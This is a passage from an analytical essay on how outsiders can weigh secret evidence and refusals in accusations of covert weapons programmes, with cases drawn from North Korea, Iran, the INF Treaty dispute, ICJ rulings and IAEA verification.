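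A refusal is more informative if the accuser asks for less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then realised it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The 1987 agreement used narrower checks. At one Soviet factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Under this approach, called managed access, the host may shield unrelated secrets while inspectors settle an agreed question. If 90 per cent of innocent states and 10 per cent of guilty ones would accept such a check, guilty states would be nine times as likely as innocent ones to refuse (a likelihood ratio of 9), and a refusal would raise a 20 per cent suspicion to 69 per cent.

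Politics also affects what inspections a state will accept. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty after a change of leadership or social unrest can lead rivals to risk agreements with intensive verification. The Soviet Union dropped its long-standing objection to inspections under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, whose colleagues decided that the military opposed them mostly to hide its own incompetence.

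### Proving a negative

Accused states often complain that nobody can prove a negative. This is true of a whole country, because inspectors would have to search places nobody has thought of to establish that it has no secret reactor. But a state can prove quite a lot about a single site, where inspectors can walk through a particular hall and confirm that there is no reactor in it.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has a covert programme and, if it does, a 50 per cent chance that the programme is at the site the accuser has named. Inspectors visit the site and find nothing, though they would detect a programme there nine times out of ten. The chance that the programme is at the site falls from 10 per cent to about 1 per cent, but the chance that the state has one somewhere falls only from 20 to 12 per cent.

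The IAEA has to make this distinction in its reports. Under agreements like Iran's, it checks declared nuclear activities and looks for undeclared ones, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) explains. Iran said it had done no research on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used fuel. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), the agency could confirm this only for the three facilities where it was monitoring for such work. To say more about the rest of the country, it needed Iran to apply the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access.

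The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that inspections could not have proved that Iraq had given up its weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman disagree. They think enough inspectors, watching every possible facility, would have satisfied the United States at far less cost than the war, and they point out that the Iraq Survey Group managed a search on this scale after the invasion. But the Survey Group could search so freely because an army had already overthrown Saddam, the outcome he had feared inspections would help bring about. Even then, its leader could not rule out that material had left the country before the war.

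A state can make the search easier by accounting for its past. Iraq destroyed chemical weapons in 1991 without inspectors present and then struggled to prove it. South Africa did much better. In 1993 President de Klerk announced that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear bombs, and his government opened its records and former weapons sites to the IAEA. He had less to fear from openness than Saddam Hussein did, because he was already negotiating an end to white minority rule and wanted foreign governments to end South Africa's isolation.

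### The empty tunnels at Kumchang-ri

North Korea let American inspectors check an accusation about a single site. In August 1998 *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had detected a huge underground complex under construction at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from the nuclear centre at Yongbyon. Some officials suspected that it would hold a reactor or a reprocessing plant. Either would have broken a 1994 agreement, under which North Korea had frozen its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. American officials conceded that they had no conclusive evidence.

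North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and asked for $300 million to let Americans see it. This response was weak evidence either way, because a state with nothing to hide could profit from charging for access to an empty site, and a guilty one could set a price that it knew nobody would pay.

In March 1999 the United States and North Korea agreed on a series of visits to Kumchang-ri. The United States said it was not paying for access, but it promised more food aid and help with growing potatoes. An American team went to the site in May and found an unfinished complex of empty tunnels. The State Department reported in June that the site had no reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or under construction, and that the underground area was poorly suited to either. It did not rule out that North Korea had meant to use the site for some other nuclear purpose. A second visit a year later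 found no significant change.

North Korea would have had time to remove equipment in the nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit. But it could not easily have changed the size and layout of the tunnels, so these were better evidence than the fact that the tunnels were empty.

Outsiders learned very little about the rest of the country from the visits to Kumchang-ri. Around the same time, North Korea was getting equipment for enriching uranium from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who sold nuclear technology abroad. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a hall at Yongbyon that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges. The accusation about Kumchang-ri was apparently wrong, but North Korea was secretly working on another route to a bomb.

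### Iran and the "alleged studies"

In Iran's case, the dispute was over documents as well as sites. In 2005 the IAEA learned of a file, which it called the "alleged studies" documentation, held by a member state widely reported to be the United States. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011) describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, slides, videos and engineering drawings. They appeared to record three Iranian projects, mostly from 2002 and 2003. One was to make "green salt", a uranium compound that can be processed further for enrichment or turned into metal. Another was to test high explosives, and the third was to fit a new payload into the nose of the Shahab-3 missile. Each project could have had an innocent purpose, but together they resembled work on a warhead.

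The agency showed Iran material from the file in early 2008. Iran replied in 117 pages that some of the people, places and organisations were real, but that the documents were forged.

Iran also complained that it had seen only electronic versions of the documents and could not prove forgery without copies. According to an Iranian account, *U.S. Ignores Outcome of IAEA Technical Examination of its Allegations*, the agency said that Washington had not allowed it to hand over copies. The complaint was fair, and the agency did not really dispute it. In its 2008 report, the IAEA regretted that it could not supply copies. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board*, ElBaradei called on the states that had provided documents to let him share them.

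According to International Business Times' *Iran dismisses bomb studies intelligence as forged*, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, Iran's ambassador to the agency, wrote that the United States had not handed over originals because it had none. That conclusion does not follow, because an accuser may withhold a genuine document to protect its source, just as an innocent state may keep inspectors out of a palace.

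The forgery claim got a partial answer. Inter Press Service, in a report sympathetic to Iran's case, pointed out that the documents lacked security markings and reported Iran's claim that someone outside the country had forged the handwritten notes on a letter that linked a private Iranian company to the studies. It contrasted the agency's lack of concern with its close comparison of the forged Niger documents and genuine letters. Outsiders could not make a similar comparison in Iran's case because they had never seen the file.

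The agency judged the file mainly by whether its contents fitted other information. By 2011 the IAEA had received material from more than ten member states, interviewed people involved and questioned the file's supplier about its forensic tests and sources. It judged the information "overall, credible". It had also confirmed that a foreign explosives expert had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, through three separate routes that included the expert himself. Another state had told the agency that he had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme. Iran and the expert both said he had come to help make tiny industrial diamonds.

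This consistency is evidence, but the ten governments may not have had ten independent sources. In 2015 inspectors also confirmed that two workshops named in the file existed and matched its descriptions, but a competent forger would have used real workshops and names.

Iran could have helped settle the matter by marking which parts of the file were true, as the agency had asked in 2008. Instead, an Iranian reply to the 2011 assessment, *Amano's New Report Repetition of Unfounded Claims*, argues that the documents were fake, that if they were real nobody had shown they came from Iran, and that if they did come from Iran, the work could have been for conventional weapons. A defence lawyer might reasonably argue this way, but Iran's government could find out which of these was true by asking its own engineers.

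### Which explanations held up

Iran explained more in 2015, during negotiations to limit its nuclear programme and lift sanctions. The IAEA accepted some of its answers in the *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015). Activities at a uranium mine, which the agency had suspected of supplying a secret programme, were consistent with Iran's declarations. A shortfall of several kilograms of uranium metal in one laboratory's accounts was within the margin of measurement error.

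Iran's answer about detonators was only partly convincing. Iran had developed detonators that can set off several explosive charges within a microsecond of one another, as one kind of nuclear bomb requires. It said it had wanted to prevent accidents with ordinary explosives, and in 2014 it listed five such accidents. The agency found that these did not fit the dates of the detonator programme and were unrelated to it. In October 2015 Iran listed six more, which had happened in the right period, although at least one did not seem to involve a detonator. Iran also said its oil industry had wanted such detonators for work in deep wells. The agency accepted that the industry does use them, but Iran dated that need to around 2007, and the detonator work had begun years earlier.

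The International Atomic Energy Agency rejected Iran's denial that it had ever modelled a nuclear explosive on computers. The agency concluded that Iran had done so before 2004 and again between 2005 and 2009, though the calculations were incomplete. Iran would not discuss some related work on explosives, saying it concerned conventional weapons. The agency had offered in 2008 to discuss ways of protecting secrets about conventional weapons during its checks.

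Iran's account of a building at the Parchin military complex failed more clearly. Member states had told the agency that Iran installed a large steel chamber there in 2000 to contain test explosions. Inspectors asked to see the site in February 2012 but did not get in until September 2015. In the meantime, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground. When inspectors entered, they found no chamber. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples from the building contained no trace of them. Coe and Vaynman's argument could explain the three-year refusal, since Parchin holds other military secrets, but it doesn't explain why Iran rebuilt this building after inspectors had asked to see it.

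The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003. The work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills. In 2011 the agency had warned that some activities might be continuing, but it now had no credible indications of any after 2009. Its board adopted a resolution on the assessment that month, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA adopts final assessment on Iranian nuclear program* (2015).

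### The archive and the samples

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took a large part of what Israel said was the archive of Iran's weapons programme. On 30 April Benjamin Netanyahu showed some of it on television and said it contained 55,000 pages and 183 compact discs. Iran called it a fabrication. The next day the IAEA (2018) repeated its 2015 assessment. The archive may have been a better answer to Iran's demand for original documents than the earlier file, but Israel had controlled the papers since the raid and chose what to publish.

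The strongest evidence came from places that inspectors could visit. In September 2018 Netanyahu named a warehouse at Turquz-Abad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019, and laboratories found particles of processed natural uranium. In 2020 Iran kept inspectors out of two other sites, Varamin and Marivan, for several months. When it let them in, they found uranium there too. Iran has suggested that saboteurs may have planted such particles. That is possible, but the saboteurs would have had to reach several sites without being caught.

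In November 2024 the agency's board asked for a full account of these findings, which the agency gave in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). According to Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), the agency concluded that three sites were part of "an undeclared structured nuclear programme" until the early 2000s and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) identifies the sites as Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan, and says that Iran kept material or equipment from the programme at Turquz-Abad from 2009 to 2018.

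One of Iran's better objections was that nothing in the alleged studies showed any use of nuclear material, and in 2008 the agency said that it had not detected any. By 2025 the agency could answer that objection with samples, which Iran could not dismiss as forged paperwork.

Iran still called the documents forgeries. In a statement in defgeopolitics' *Tehran* (2025), it blamed Israel for them, said it had never had undeclared sites or activities, and pointed out that it had given inspectors access and let them take samples. Inspectors did get access, and it gave them much of the evidence against the denial. In a June 2025 resolution, the agency's board regretted that Iran had not given technically credible explanations for the undeclared material (IAEA, 2025).

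Iran has a stronger case about its recent conduct, because the 2025 conclusion about a structured programme concerned work that ended more than 20 years earlier. But the *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, overstates that case when it says that the absence of evidence of diversion to military purposes "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of the programme. Inspectors did not have access to the whole country, so their failure to find a current weapons programme was only modest evidence that none existed.

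Inspectors have since lost access to much of what they used to check in Iran. In January 2026 the agency told Iran that, without declarations and access for the affected facilities, it would be unable to conclude that Iran had not diverted declared material (IAEA, 2026). This refusal is harder to interpret than the earlier ones. After the attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026, even a government with no weapons programme would have reason to fear that an inspector's report could help someone choose the next targets.

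## How other governments and courts judge evidence they cannot see

A close ally may read the accuser's intelligence reports, question the analysts who wrote them and compare their answers with what the ally's own satellites and agents have found. Other governments mostly see what the accuser publishes, though some have capable intelligence services of their own. They can also ask an ally that has read the reports what it thinks. The public can check only the published evidence and has to decide whom to trust about the rest.

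An ally's agreement is most informative if the ally has its own sources. Suppose, for illustration, that such an ally would endorse 90 per cent of true accusations and 15 per cent of false ones. Its endorsement should raise the probability that an accusation is true from 20 per cent to 60 per cent. An ally that had read only the accuser's file would repeat many of the accuser's mistakes, and might endorse 60 per cent of false accusations as well as 90 per cent of true ones. Its endorsement should raise the same 20 per cent probability only to 27 per cent. Ten allies who had all read that file would add little more, because the same errors would mislead them all.

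The public may give secret evidence too much credit. In three experiments published in 2014, the psychologists Mark Travers, Leaf Van Boven and Charles Judd found that people who had to recommend a foreign policy gave more weight to information labelled secret than to information labelled public. People also thought a government document was of higher quality if it was described as secret, and thought better of decisions that others had based on secret information. The psychologists called this a "secrecy heuristic". But the participants could read the information, which people who hear an accusation usually can't do, so the experiments don't show how far the public would believe a government that only says it has evidence.

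### How NATO came to accept the charge against Russia

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that violated the treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2014) noted that the accusation included no details of the missile and no evidence. Russia denied the accusation, complained about the lack of details and accused the United States of its own violations. In its 2016 report, the United States still did not identify the missile or say how many tests there had been or where, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.: Russian INF Treaty Breach Persists*.

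Outsiders had to guess what the Americans had seen. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, suggested that Russia might have tested a naval missile from a mobile launcher on land. That would have broken the treaty's testing rules without producing a new ground-launched weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says* reports that congressional researchers doubted this because American officials had repeatedly called the missile ground-launched.

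The United States told Russia more than it told the public. According to the U.S. State Department's *Russia's Violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018), it gave Moscow the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies involved and the Russian designator for the launcher's chassis. The department says Russia denied for more than four years that the missile existed, and admitted it only after Washington published its name, 9M729, in late 2017. This account of private talks comes from the accuser, but Russia did have a new missile, and if it received those details, it almost certainly knew which missile the Americans meant.

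Daniel Coats, the director of national intelligence, explained the accusation at a press briefing in November 2018, which his office published as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. The treaty allowed a country to test a longer-range missile from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to a range well over 500 kilometres, and had then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to a range below 500 kilometres. Either flight might have been legal on its own, so the accusation depended on the two missiles being the same, and Coats offered no public evidence that they were.

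It is hard to see which source this outline would have endangered in 2014. If Moscow already had the coordinates, secrecy mainly kept them from everyone else. The evidence that both launchers had fired the same missile may well have been more sensitive.

The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), the alliance of the United States, Canada and European countries, toughened its public position in stages.

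| Date | NATO's public position | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | Called for "full and verifiable compliance" | The United States had accused Russia without naming the missile |
| December 2017 | A Russian missile system "raises serious concerns" | Washington had named the missile and briefed allied defence ministers |
| July 2018 | A violation was "the most plausible assessment" | Russia had still not given an answer that satisfied the allies |
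| December 2018 | Allies "have concluded" that the missile violates the treaty | Washington had shared more intelligence and described the tests publicly |

Kubiak writes in *The INF Treaty* (2018) that some European governments at first did not find the American evidence compelling enough, and that Washington took more than three years to persuade its allies. The wording in NATO's *Statement by the North Atlantic Council* (2017) came after a briefing by Jim Mattis, the American defence secretary, according to RFE/RL. DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system* (2018) reported that the United States had recently shared its intelligence with the alliance.

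Politics may have helped too. In October 2018 President Trump announced that he would leave the treaty, which surprised most allies and gave them a reason to present a united position. But they had already called a violation the most plausible explanation three months earlier, when they still hoped to save the treaty.

The Netherlands did more than endorse the American finding. Its foreign and defence ministers wrote in November 2018 that they could "independently confirm" the missile's development, according to The Moscow Times' *Dutch Ministers Accuse Russia of Developing Cruise Missile Violating INF Treaty* (2018). When members of parliament asked how, the ministers replied that they had analysed both intelligence the Netherlands had obtained itself and intelligence from partners, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2019), a record of questions and answers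 from the Dutch lower house. They said the missile's range was substantially more than 500 kilometres, but refused to give the exact range, the number of missiles, their locations or the type of intelligence. The ministers' confirmation therefore gave Dutch voters some further reason to believe the finding, but voters could not tell how much of the evidence was American.

### Russia's display of the 9M729

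On 23 January 2019 Russia invited foreign military attachés and journalists to a park near Moscow to see the disputed 9M729 missile system. It showed the launcher and the tube that holds the missile, but not the missile itself, according to The Diplomat's *Russia Holds Briefing on Alleged INF Treaty-Busting Missile* (2019). American officials stayed away, according to a source cited in TASS's *Foreign military attaches, media get a look at 9M729 for Iskander-M launchers*. Russian officers said the missile had the same engine and fuel system as an older, permitted missile but a heavier warhead, so it could fly only 480 kilometres.

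Nobody could check that range by looking at a closed tube. Podvig was more interested in a statement by the head of Russia's missile forces, General Matveyevsky, that every ground-launched missile tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the treaty's limit. In *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile* (2019), he argued that the United States should say whether the statement was false, which it could have done without revealing how it knew.

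Most foreign diplomats at the event would not tell AFP whether it had convinced them. An aide to a Chinese attaché said that he saw no evidence of a violation and that the Americans had shown nothing concrete. NATO's members repeated their accusation nine days later. Neither side could send inspectors to settle the matter, because the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

Governments outside the alliance mostly avoided taking sides. In December 2018 the UN General Assembly rejected a Russian draft resolution about preserving the treaty, with 43 states in favour, 46 against and 78 abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Rejects Resolution Calling for Strengthening Russian-United States Compliance*. The draft did not address whether the missile was legal, so the vote is weak evidence of what those governments believed.

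The best public evidence appeared six years after the treaty ended. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) describes photographs of fragments marked 9M729, from an attack on 5 October 2025 on a village more than 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Jeffrey Lewis, an American missile specialist, thought the fragments looked consistent with that missile. A military source told the agency that one 9M729 had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Russia could have extended the missile's range after 2019, so the evidence doesn't prove that the tests broke the treaty. But it makes Russia's claim of a 480-kilometre range much harder to believe, because Russia would have had to more than double the range of a missile already in service.

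### What the International Court of Justice requires

The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence has to be. At the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, a party that asserts a fact normally has to prove it. The court's statute doesn't set a standard of proof, and the judges have worded it differently in different cases.

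Their first case, *Corfu Channel*, dealt with an accuser who could not get at the evidence. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil. In 1949 the judges ruled that a state in this position may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided its inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts the court sent to the coast found that lookouts should have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships.

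Britain also claimed that Yugoslav ships had laid the mines, partly on the word of a former Yugoslav naval officer. The judges treated what he had heard from others as mere allegation, and said that such a grave charge needed more certainty than Britain had achieved. Britain proved that Albania knew about the mines, but not who had laid them.

The court asked Britain for the naval orders for the destroyers' voyage, and Britain refused to produce them. The judges drew no conclusion from the refusal and assessed the voyage by what the ships had done. Keeping the orders secret therefore did not harm Britain's case, but Britain could not use them as evidence either.

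The United States took secrecy further in the case that Nicaragua brought against it in 1984 for supporting the contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours. Washington said it was defending El Salvador because Nicaragua was arming rebels there. In January 1985 it withdrew, partly on the ground that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not show to a court with judges from the Soviet bloc. The judges continued without it and found in 1986 that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, but that the evidence did not show that Nicaragua's government was responsible. They also held that supplying arms to rebels was not in itself an armed attack, so the American defence might have failed even with secret evidence of the shipments.

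In the ruling on Nicaragua, the judges gave particular weight to officials' statements that went against their own government's interests. The ruling also limits collective self-defence, in which one state uses force to protect another. The victim must declare that it has been attacked and ask for help.

In *Oil Platforms*, Iran sued the United States for destroying Iranian platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile had struck a tanker and a mine had damaged an American warship. Mines found near the warship had serial numbers that matched those of mines on an Iranian vessel. In 2003 the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". They held that the United States had to prove that Iran had attacked it, and that the United States had failed to do so. They rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds.

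### How sure a state must be before using force

Judge Rosalyn Higgins complained in a separate opinion in *Oil Platforms* that the court had rejected the American evidence without saying what standard of proof it required. Lawyers still disagree about what that standard should be. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American professor of international law, argues that a state needs clear and convincing evidence before it uses force in self-defence. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed in 2012 that a state should have a "reasonable and objective basis" for concluding that an attack is imminent.

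If clear and convincing evidence means at least 75 per cent confidence, a government that is 60 per cent sure would have to wait. Under the lower standard of a reasonable basis, it might decide that 60 per cent was enough and attack. The lower standard protects a state that would otherwise not know the threat was real until it was attacked, but it also makes an attack on an innocent state more likely. Courts can't remove this trade-off, since they usually rule years after the bombing.

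A prior dispute is whether a state may strike before any attack has begun. Just Security quotes Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read those words strictly, while others accept force against an imminent attack. The second group usually cites an 1841 formula by Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, which required an overwhelming necessity that left no time for deliberation. On that view, an accuser has to prove when the other state will attack as well as what it is building, and evidence of timing is likely to come from the accuser's most secret sources.

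### The norm on cyber accusations

Governments often accuse other states of hacking, but few of these accusations reach a court. In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN that such accusations "should be substantiated". They also agreed that an attack's apparent origin in a country might not be enough to blame its government. The General Assembly asked states to be guided by their report, but it isn't a treaty, and it doesn't specify how much evidence an accuser should produce or who should see it.

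Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that no international law required a state to reveal its evidence before responding to a cyberattack. Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, took the same view in 2018. A government can hold this view and still follow the norm, for example by showing its evidence to allies. But Russia and China can fairly complain that evidence shared privately does not help an accused state answer the charge.

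Even if a government has no duty to publish its evidence, a mistake can have legal consequences. If it blames the wrong state and retaliates with countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be illegal, it has itself broken the law.

The wording of a joint accusation can indicate how much each government is willing to allege. In July 2021 the United States and Britain blamed hackers backed by the Chinese state for an attack on Microsoft's email servers. The European Union said that the hackers had worked from Chinese territory, but did not say that Beijing had directed them. Outsiders could not tell whether European officials had seen weaker evidence or wanted to avoid a quarrel.

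### Special advocates and summaries

Britain has tried to let judges use secret evidence without leaving the accused undefended. Since the late 1990s a special commission has heard appeals by foreigners the government wants to deport on national security grounds. The accused and his lawyers leave the room while the judges consider secret evidence. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, stays to challenge the evidence on the accused's behalf and to argue that he should see more of it. Canada adopted a similar system in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure that gave the accused no such help.

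The main objection to special advocates is that they normally can't discuss the secret evidence with the person they are defending. Suppose an informant says the accused met a bomb-maker in Istanbul on 3 March. The accused may have spent that day in a hospital in Leeds, but the advocate can't ask him where he was without revealing the allegation. The advocate can still look for contradictions in the informant's reports, but will often miss a fact that would disprove the allegation.

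In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that detained terrorism suspects must receive enough information about the allegations to instruct their advocates. The same year, Britain's highest court applied this rule to suspects under strict curfews. A summary can be enough if it contains more than general assertions. If even a summary would expose an informant, the government may have to choose between disclosing it and dropping that part of its case.

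The European Union's highest court took a similar approach in the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen because the UN had listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. It accepted in 2013 that secrecy might justify giving him only a summary. But the EU had produced no evidence to support the summary's allegations, so the court upheld a lower court's 2010 decision to annul the freeze.

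A special advocate could be useful when one state accuses another. With access to the American file on Iraq, an advocate could have asked who had interviewed the main informant on mobile laboratories. But the accused government would have to trust a lawyer whom its rival had cleared, and that government could identify a source from a summary more easily than most defendants could. There is also no judge who can force the accusing state to disclose its evidence or drop the charge, so a state that dislikes the terms can skip the hearing and make its case to the press.

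### The case for attacking Iran in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. Benjamin Netanyahu said that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine nuclear bombs and had recently taken new steps to turn it into weapons. On 22 June American aircraft bombed the nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The U.S. Mission to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i* (2025) described the American strikes as collective self-defence, meant to remove the threat that Iran's nuclear programme posed to Israel and to international peace.

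Others could check the claim about uranium. In May the IAEA had reported that Iran held about 409 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level most power reactors use. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms of this material is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so the stock was indeed enough for nine. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations.

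The claim about weapons work rested on intelligence that Israel had shown mostly to other governments. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had seen this material and were not convinced that Iran had decided to build a bomb. In March Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that American intelligence agencies still believed Iran was not building one and that its supreme leader had not authorised it. When reporters raised this in June, Trump said he didn't care what she had said. Gabbard then said that Iran could produce a weapon within weeks or months if it decided to. Both statements could be true, since a country can be able to build a weapon without having decided to do so.

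Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said a few days after the Israeli attack that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. Iran went further in a reply published by the United Nations (2025), saying there was no credible evidence that it had diverted nuclear material to weapons. It also accused the United States of relying on speculation about Iran's future intentions.

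Gabbard's testimony deserves extra weight, by the judges' reasoning in the Nicaragua case, because it damaged the argument her own government later made. The American agencies were also unusually well placed to judge Israel's evidence, since they could see the secret material, had their own sources and had no obvious reason to protect Iran.

An accuser could still argue, as in *Corfu Channel*, that Iran controlled the evidence, and that its uranium allowed the inference that it had decided to make a bomb. Iran had little civilian need for so much uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but it might have wanted the stock for bargaining, or to keep the option of building a bomb later. The uranium is strong evidence that Iran wanted to be close to having a weapon but much weaker evidence that it had decided to make one, which leaves plenty of room for reasonable doubt. The accuser would come closer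 to succeeding under a reasonable-basis standard, but would still have to show that an attack was imminent.

Other governments disagreed about whether the attacks were justified as well as about the facts. An ally could believe everything the Americans said about the uranium and still think the bombing was illegal. Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, said Israel was doing the "dirty work" for everyone. President Macron of France shared the aim of preventing an Iranian bomb but said the American strikes had no legal basis. Russia and China condemned the attacks.

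### The case for attacking Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and both sent letters to the Security Council on 10 March. According to *At the UN the attack on Iran* (Meletis, 2026), the letters listed Iran's steps towards nuclear weapons and the growth of its missile forces. In the American letter, Michael Waltz (2026), the US ambassador to the UN, described the attacks as "necessary and proportionate" (quoted in McBrien, 2026, *U.S. Submits Article 51 Letter on 'Operation Epic Fury' to UNSC*). He wrote that the strikes of June 2025 had been "crippling" and that Iran had since refused to negotiate in good faith.

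Washington's claim of success in 2025 made its case harder to prove in 2026. Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, a critique by a lawyer who had helped draft such letters, cites Trump's claim that the earlier strikes had "obliterated" the nuclear sites. If that was true, showing an urgent nuclear threat in February 2026 would have required evidence of what Iran had rebuilt or hidden since. The IAEA could neither provide that evidence nor rule out such activity, because its inspectors had lost access to the affected sites.

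Supporters of the attack offered different legal arguments, which need different evidence. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice's *Legal Position* (2026), a paper from an Israeli advocacy group, defends the attack as pre-emptive self-defence against an imminent threat. That argument depends on evidence that Iran was about to attack. A State Department statement of 21 April, reprinted in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), calls the campaign the latest round of an armed conflict that was already under way. On this view, the United States had to show that the earlier conflict had not ended and that using force again was necessary, but it did not have to prove that a new attack was imminent.

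Jewish Insider's *Trump administration memo details legal case for Iran war, cites Israeli request* (2026) reports that the legal adviser Reed Rubinstein, who wrote the statement, relied on decades of evidence against Iran. A long record of Iranian attacks could support the claim of a continuing conflict, but it is much weaker evidence of what Iran was doing in its nuclear programme in early 2026.

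The statement also said that the United States was fighting at Israel's request. Several officials had earlier resisted the suggestion that Israel had forced the United States to act. But admitting the request helped the legal case, because the Nicaragua judgment requires one for collective self-defence. In that case, El Salvador had asked for help only long after the American operations began, and the judges counted the delay against the United States. To rely on Israel's request, the United States would have to show that Israel made it before 28 February.

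Article 51 requires a state to report its use of force to the Security Council immediately, but doesn't mention publishing evidence. The Carnegie Endowment reads the duty as requiring a compelling legal justification, but the text doesn't require one. Congress was a better place for the US government to share secrets. The Reiss Center on Law and Security's *Report 20260302A* (2026), an entry in a database of presidential reports on the use of force, records that Trump notified Congress on 2 March and lists no classified annex. The public therefore cannot assume that the notification gave legislators a fuller secret case to test, although the government may still have had secret evidence and briefed them on it separately.

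## International bodies that receive secret evidence

A government that is afraid to publish its evidence can show it in confidence to an international organisation, which checks it and publishes only a conclusion. By Carnegie and Carson's count, almost half of international organisations have some procedure for protecting members' secrets. The IAEA is the main example for covert weapons programmes.

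Suppose an intelligence service learns from an agent that a state is enriching uranium behind a tractor factory. It gives a few IAEA officials the factory's location, and perhaps a satellite image, without mentioning the agent. The officials compare the tip with the IAEA's file on the state, which may contain the state's own declarations, inspectors' findings, commercial satellite images, trade databases and intelligence from other governments (Carnegie Endowment, 2012). If a database shows the factory importing vacuum pumps that no tractor maker needs, the IAEA can ask the state about them. If the answer is unconvincing, it can ask to visit the factory and take swabs. If the swabs contain enriched uranium, it can report that finding, and the agent's existence can stay secret. If the state keeps the inspectors out, the IAEA can report the refusal.

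The report goes to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member states and can refer the accused state to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. But it can offer a finding that other governments may accept when they would not take the accuser's word. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that intelligence agencies may be unable to persuade other governments on their own, because their methods are opaque and they have a national bias.

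### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its inspection agreement with the IAEA took effect only in April 1992. The next month, North Korea declared a small amount of plutonium, which it said it had extracted from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the extraction waste.

Chemists can learn a good deal about the plutonium's history from such samples. The mix of plutonium isotopes depends on how long the fuel was in the reactor, and the plutonium and waste from one batch of fuel should match. One isotope also decays into americium at a known rate, so chemists can estimate when the plutonium was last purified.

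In April 1993, the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the Security Council that North Korea's plutonium and waste samples did not match, and compared them to two gloves from different pairs, in a briefing the agency has published (IAEA 1993). The waste indicated that North Korea had separated some plutonium it had not declared, and the declared plutonium implied waste that inspectors had not seen. The analyses also suggested that the plutonium had been separated in several operations rather than one. They could not show whether the missing plutonium amounted to grams or to the kilograms needed for a bomb.

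North Korea may have allowed the sampling because it did not know how much the laboratories could learn. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from the American government laboratory PNNL, participants recall that the IAEA had only just gained access to advanced sampling techniques through its work in Iraq.

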